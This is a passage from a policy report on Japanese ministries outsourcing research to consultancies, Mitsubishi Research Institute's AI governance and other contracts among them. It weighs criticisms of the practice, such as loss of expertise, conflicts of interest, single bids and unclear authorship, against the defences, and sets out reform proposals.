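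Contract prices are harder to find than the names of the contractors. MIC has budgeted 40 million yen a year for research on AI governance, including updates to the guidelines, but this is the most it expects to spend on the programme, not PwC's fee. In fiscal 2021, more than a third of the AI networking money went on one symposium. Even a published price for Mizuho's work would be hard to interpret, because METI bought the AI and online commerce research together.

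Each review sheet lists the previous year's payees. MIC renamed the programme in fiscal 2022, so a search for the old title could miss later years. The fiscal 2022 sheet lists one translation contract on two lines. The second line is almost certainly a mistake, because the payments add up to roughly MIC's total only if you count that contract once.

A firm missing from one sheet may still have had AI work from the ministry. For example, NTT Data Institute's technology study of March 2022 fell in fiscal 2021, but the firm is not among that year's AI networking payees because another MIC office commissioned the study. MRI could also have had contracts from other offices.

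In 2021 an outside reviewer objected to MIC measuring the programme's success by counting international bodies, and suggested asking whether Japan's delegates had received the information they needed. MIC's next sheet describes the results in words and mentions presentations at the OECD and talks with the United States, France and Germany. It does not link them to particular contractors' reports.

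It is unclear which contractor ran the AI surveys for the latest white paper. MIC's July 2026 summary has AI as the special theme and draws on international surveys of individuals and companies. InfoCom Research delivered *国内外のICT市場の動向等に関する調査研究の請負 報告書* (2026) that March, but the report covers technology markets and does not show that InfoCom ran the surveys.

The table covers only part of the government's AI work. It includes one programme that the Cabinet Office probably funded, which is AISI's working group, but not the contracts for the Cabinet Office's own panels on AI principles and law. It also leaves out the Digital Agency's technology map, MIC's study groups on online disinformation and any other AI studies MRI did for METI. MRI's share of all AI commissions could therefore be considerably larger than its share of the table, where it has three rows.

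## Objections to outsourced policy analysis, and the replies

Critics of outsourced policy analysis have five main complaints: ministries lose expertise, contractors shape policy out of public view, firms advise the government while also selling to companies that its policies affect, few firms compete for the work, and the public can't tell who wrote what. Nearly all of this criticism is about the system as a whole rather than MRI.

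### How much ministries buy

Japan has no official statistics on what ministries pay consultancies. A University of Tokyo study group (2024), in *行政におけるコンサルティングサービスの役割の課題と展望*, compiled its own from the contract lists that ministries publish. It covered 55 companies that won government work between fiscal 2018 and 2022. Each was either classed as a consultancy in business directories or belonged to the same corporate group as one that was. The study group excluded contracts for goods and public works and sorted the rest by keywords in their titles.

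MRI and its affiliate MRI Research Associates are both among the 55. The list also includes audit firms and IBM Japan, but not InfoCom Research, Simplex or OMC, which did much of MIC's early AI work. The paper gives no totals for individual firms.

| Purchases from the 55 firms (billion yen) | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2022 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All services | 50.9 | 89.1 | 75% |
| Research and programme administration | 37.7 | 64.0 | 70% |
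| Research and programme administration, contracts under 150 million yen only | 23.4 | 34.6 | 48% |
| IT systems | 12.9 | 24.9 | 93% |

The third row is the best guide to ordinary policy work. The overall total jumped to 170.5 billion yen in fiscal 2020, mainly because ministries hired firms to run pandemic programmes and the tax agency bought a system upgrade for about 30 billion yen. Even the third row mixes research with administration, since contract titles often don't distinguish them. The paper's example is a Cabinet Secretariat contract for "research" that was actually for administering large technology trials. MRI issued the call for proposals for those trials.

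The paper came out of a joint project with PwC Consulting, and seven of the study group's 15 members worked for PwC or Japan Research Institute, both of which sell to ministries. Readers can check the paper's spending figures against the public lists, but its recommendations warrant more caution.

METI, MIC and the health and environment ministries outsource a lot and rely heavily on consultancies. The transport and education ministries also outsource a lot, but the transport ministry sends more of its money to non-profit foundations and the education ministry sends more to universities. The group suggests that METI uses consultancies because it likes to work through guidelines and "visions", which a bureau can issue on its own authority, while laws require negotiation with the Diet and many other parties. The group did not test this explanation, but it fits the AI Guidelines for Business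 well.

The best figures on MRI itself come from an older source, Harada (2012), *中央省庁における情報資源調達活動の実証研究*, which analysed 1,074 studies that 13 ministries and agencies commissioned in fiscal 2010 for a total of 17.25 billion yen. MRI came first, with 65 studies for 11 of the 13 bodies, worth 1.93 billion yen, or 11 per cent of the total. That was three times as much as the next firm in Harada's ranking, Mizuho Information & Research Institute. The data exclude the transport ministry, a very large buyer, so MRI's share of all commissioned research may have been quite different.

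Other governments have also spent more on consultants, according to figures that the Tokyo group collected:

| Country | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan | ¥50.9bn (fiscal 2018) | ¥89.1bn (fiscal 2022) |
| Britain | £513m (2015) | £1,525m (2017) |
| Germany | €434m (2020) | €580m (2021) |
| Australia | A$352m (2012–13) | A$888m (2021–22) |

These figures can't be used to rank the countries, because each government defines consulting differently. In Britain, the departments' own figures for 2017 add up to £332 million, about a fifth of the Cabinet Office's estimate. France spent about €890 million in 2021, but €640 million of that was for IT.

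### Loss of expertise

An official who commissions a study may learn only its result, missing what the person doing it learns from false starts and corrections. Harada feared that ministries would stop producing policy information and merely distribute it, and so lose their reason to exist as expert bodies. A Digital Agency official told the Tokyo group that ministries could come to depend on outside suppliers for policy work, as they did for government IT because only the suppliers understood the systems. Buying the expertise back is expensive, and a ministry without it struggles to judge what it is buying.

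The usual defence of outsourcing is that officials have no time to do the research themselves. Former officials described days full of Diet business and negotiation with other offices. Ministries can't delegate that work, so they outsource fact-finding instead. AISI, with its few dozen staff, is an extreme case. But staff shortages are partly a political choice. Australia capped the size of its civil service from 2015, and departments then hired consultants for policy work that their own staff could no longer cover.

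Another defence of outsourcing is that officials change posts every two or three years, while a specialist at a firm might stay with a subject for longer. But consultants often change jobs too, and competitive tendering scatters the knowledge among firms, which weakens this defence. A former health ministry official said that people forget commissioned reports once the official in charge moves on, and that the ministry sometimes orders a similar study a few years later.

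Outsourcing doesn't exclude officials completely. Harada, who had taken part in such projects, wrote that officials normally sit in on contractors' study meetings, where they learn useful information long before the final report. They also assess the finished work. In May 2025 a state research institute for land and infrastructure told MRI that its study of self-driving vehicles at airports had scored 75 points. But these assessments are reliable only if the assessors know the subject, and critics expect ministries to lose that knowledge.

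There is little evidence that outsourcing erodes officials' expertise. The Tokyo group's account of Japan rests on 14 interviews, nine of them with consultants, and nobody has measured officials' expertise before and after years of outsourcing. The group sensibly suggests that buying much the same work year after year is a warning sign that a ministry should probably be doing that work itself.

### Influence through options and drafts

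A contractor that drafts a panel's papers, as MRI did for the plant-safety guideline, can leave out an option without anyone noticing. Even the panel's experts may not catch the omission. Adachi, in *The vital need for a mature policy market*, cites the public administration scholar Yamaya Kiyoshi, who argued that members of advisory councils know too little about policy analysis to do more than approve what officials or commissioned think tanks put before them.

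Consultants themselves describe a less powerful role. One told the Tokyo group that much government work consists of looking for evidence to support a direction the ministry has already chosen. The budget process makes this likely. Officials have to explain a project to get money for it, and the division in charge then writes a specification within its own remit, so the big choices have often been made before a firm is hired.

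Adachi sees the same pattern from outside and thinks it does real damage. In his view, ministries tend to use findings that favour a policy they have already chosen, and have little interest in comparing alternatives fairly. His main example is airports. In 2010 the transport ministry compared passenger numbers for 2008 with forecasts and found that about 90 per cent of the airports it checked had fallen far short. Kitakyushu Airport had 1.11 million passengers in 2007, about 40 per cent of the number forecast by an institute led by retired officials of that ministry.

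Adachi blames the lack of a "mature policy market", in which analysts inside and outside government put forward competing proposals. In a survey of 181 Japanese research organisations, 1,610 of the 2,726 projects completed in fiscal 2012 were commissioned, and public bodies paid for 1,339 of those. That is 83 per cent, not the "almost 90%" Adachi gives, but it is still high enough to make an analyst wary of displeasing a ministry. Adachi recommends more outside analysis from bodies that don't depend on the ministry for their income.

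Independent think tanks have struggled in Japan. Suzuki (2011), in *日本になぜ（米国型）シンクタンクが育たなかったのか？*, describes a wave of non-profit ones founded around 1997, including the Tokyo Foundation, which he helped to set up. By 2004 most had closed, shrunk or changed character, often because their backers stopped paying. So if ministries stopped commissioning research, independent analysts would probably not fill the gap.

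Defenders also point out that officials approve the text and answer for it. This matters because the public knows which ministry to blame, but officials can approve a text without considering the options the contractor left out. Contractors probably have little say over whether to have a policy and more over its details, which make up most of the policy in a technical guideline.

### Advising government while selling to companies

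MRI keeps its government work and its private consulting in separate divisions, according to its profile on a student job site. This may help to keep clients' affairs apart, but that depends on who is allowed to see each client's information, which a list of divisions doesn't show.

MRI also campaigns for policies of its own. In August 2024 it published *信頼ある生成AIの利活用に向けて*, a proposal on trustworthy generative AI. In its survey of about 10,000 workers in five industries, more than half wanted to use generative AI at work but only 14.6 per cent did, and over 60 per cent worried about issues such as accuracy, safety and security. MRI estimated with its own model that trustworthy AI, together with better conditions for using it at work, would add about 21 trillion yen of value in those industries. It called for suppliers, business users and independent bodies to evaluate AI systems, for a certification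 scheme that small firms could afford, and for Japan to develop its own energy-saving, reliable AI.

About six months later, IPA advertised the contract for AISI's working group, which now has a subgroup on conformity assessment. MRI had publicly argued for third-party evaluation before it became secretariat of a group that works on how to do it. If evaluation becomes routine, companies will need help with it, and MRI would be well placed to sell that help.

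The timing is a reason for care, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing and doesn't show that MRI's proposal influenced the tender. MRI made the proposal openly, so IPA could take it into account, and a firm that had studied the subject was an obvious candidate for the job. AISI existed to promote AI safety evaluation anyway.

The proposals in *新・未来社会構想* (May 2025) are closer to what the group sells. MRI looked ahead to 2040 and recommended that Japan raise its "digital self-sufficiency", build up domestic digital industries in selected fields, and use digital technology to overhaul public services. MRI's IT business could gain from such a programme. The advice may still be right, but a ministry that uses it should also consult someone with no commercial interest in the outcome.

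Sometimes a ministry wants a firm that works with both government and business. In 2024 METI hired MRI to run a consortium of companies interested in "human capital management", which means treating employees' skills as an asset to invest in and report on. MRI's job was to help member companies put the idea into practice, and a firm without business contacts would have been little use for that.

Confidential information can pass from one client to another. In Australia, a consulting firm partner who was advising the government on a law against tax avoidance shared confidential drafts with colleagues, and information about the law reached companies including Google and Uber. The Tokyo paper describes the case without naming the firm in its text, but its footnotes identify PwC Australia, which belongs to the same international network as the paper's co-sponsor.

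Nothing comparable is known about MRI. Japanese ministries can bar firms from bidding, and METI's rules also let it stop their subsidies. Ministries publish some of these penalties. In April 2025 the Cabinet Office suspended another research firm for four months for refusing to sign a contract after winning the tender. A brief search of suspension notices and audit findings found none against MRI, but ministries publish their notices separately, so this is only weak evidence of a clean record.

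### Thin competition

Single bids were common in MIC's AI programme, and MRI has also won work as the only bidder. In April 2026 it was the only firm to submit a proposal for a METI project on regional recycling, at a price of 99,996,000 yen. METI published three outside reviewers' comments and their scores of 82, 95 and 95. One reviewer cited results from fiscal 2025, which suggests that MRI was already doing the work and that a newcomer would have had trouble catching up. Another wanted more concrete recommendations for local authorities.

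Even an open tender doesn't guarantee a contest. Harada noted that a ministry can set entry conditions so narrow that only one bidder qualifies.

The market as a whole is more open than single tenders suggest. The 14 organisations with at least ten studies each in Harada's data won about 30 per cent of the studies and 25 per cent of the money, so most of the work went to smaller suppliers. Harada contrasted this with "consultocracy", a term for the influence that a few global consultancies gained over public-sector reform in Western countries in the 1990s. The AI governance contracts have also gone to different contractors over time. But a ministry deals with one contractor at a time, and having many suppliers in the market is little help if no others bid for its project.

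### Unclear authorship

Before 2009 outsiders had little chance of finding out who had written the government's commissioned studies. In 2008 a member of the Diet complained about a commissioned report that existed in only three copies and took more than half its content from other organisations' reports and websites. The government then told ministries to publish the contractors' names and the prices of commissioned studies.

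Some public bodies disclose their contracts well. AIST lists the contractor, price and type of contract for each study, including a power grid study for which it paid MRI 39.6 million yen in fiscal 2025. METI's energy agency went further for a nuclear decommissioning subsidy that MRI helps to administer. It disclosed a 100 million yen subcontract to MRI Research Associates and the 2.1 million yen that this affiliate paid another company to transcribe meetings.

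The reports themselves are harder to get. In the survey Adachi used, research organisations had not made public the results of 676 of the 1,610 commissioned projects (42 per cent). Some of those will have contained trade secrets or sensitive information. The figure is from fiscal 2012 and may have improved since.

Even a complete list of contractors wouldn't show who wrote a particular passage of a guideline. Ministries could easily fix much of this problem by naming the contractor on the document and publishing the first draft next to the final text. Some experts might speak less freely if readers could trace every change, but the ministry could publish the drafts without saying who asked for each change.

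### Proposed reforms

The Tokyo group wants ministries to hire more mid-career specialists, exchange staff with firms, and decide in advance which work to keep in-house. It says officials should define the questions themselves, and contracts should include information barriers and conflict-of-interest checks. It also recommends a guide for buyers like Britain's *Consultancy Playbook*, which tells departments to define the problem before they hire anyone and to avoid repeatedly buying the same skills.

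Bringing the work in-house has proved harder. Britain set up a consulting team inside government in 2021 and closed it in 2023, after departments made little use of it. Germany's publicly owned consultancy, PD, has about 750 consultants, and its public owners can hire it without a tender. Private competitors complain that this exemption is unfair and that PD passes about half its revenue to private subcontractors.

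In 2022 the French prime minister told ministries to cut spending on strategy and organisation consultants by 15 per cent, and they cut it by 35 per cent. The Senate passed a bill that would make firms declare their interests before starting work and make the government report to parliament every year on its use of consultants. The bill was still pending in the lower house in January 2024. For Japan, the declaration of interests looks like the most useful of these ideas, because it would deal with dual roles without barring firms that know the industry.

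The group's other main proposal is an archive that would let officials find and reuse old reports. The ministries could run it, or the firms could run it jointly, with the ministries' permission. The second option would need no new officials, but it would leave the government dependent on its contractors for access to research it had already paid for.
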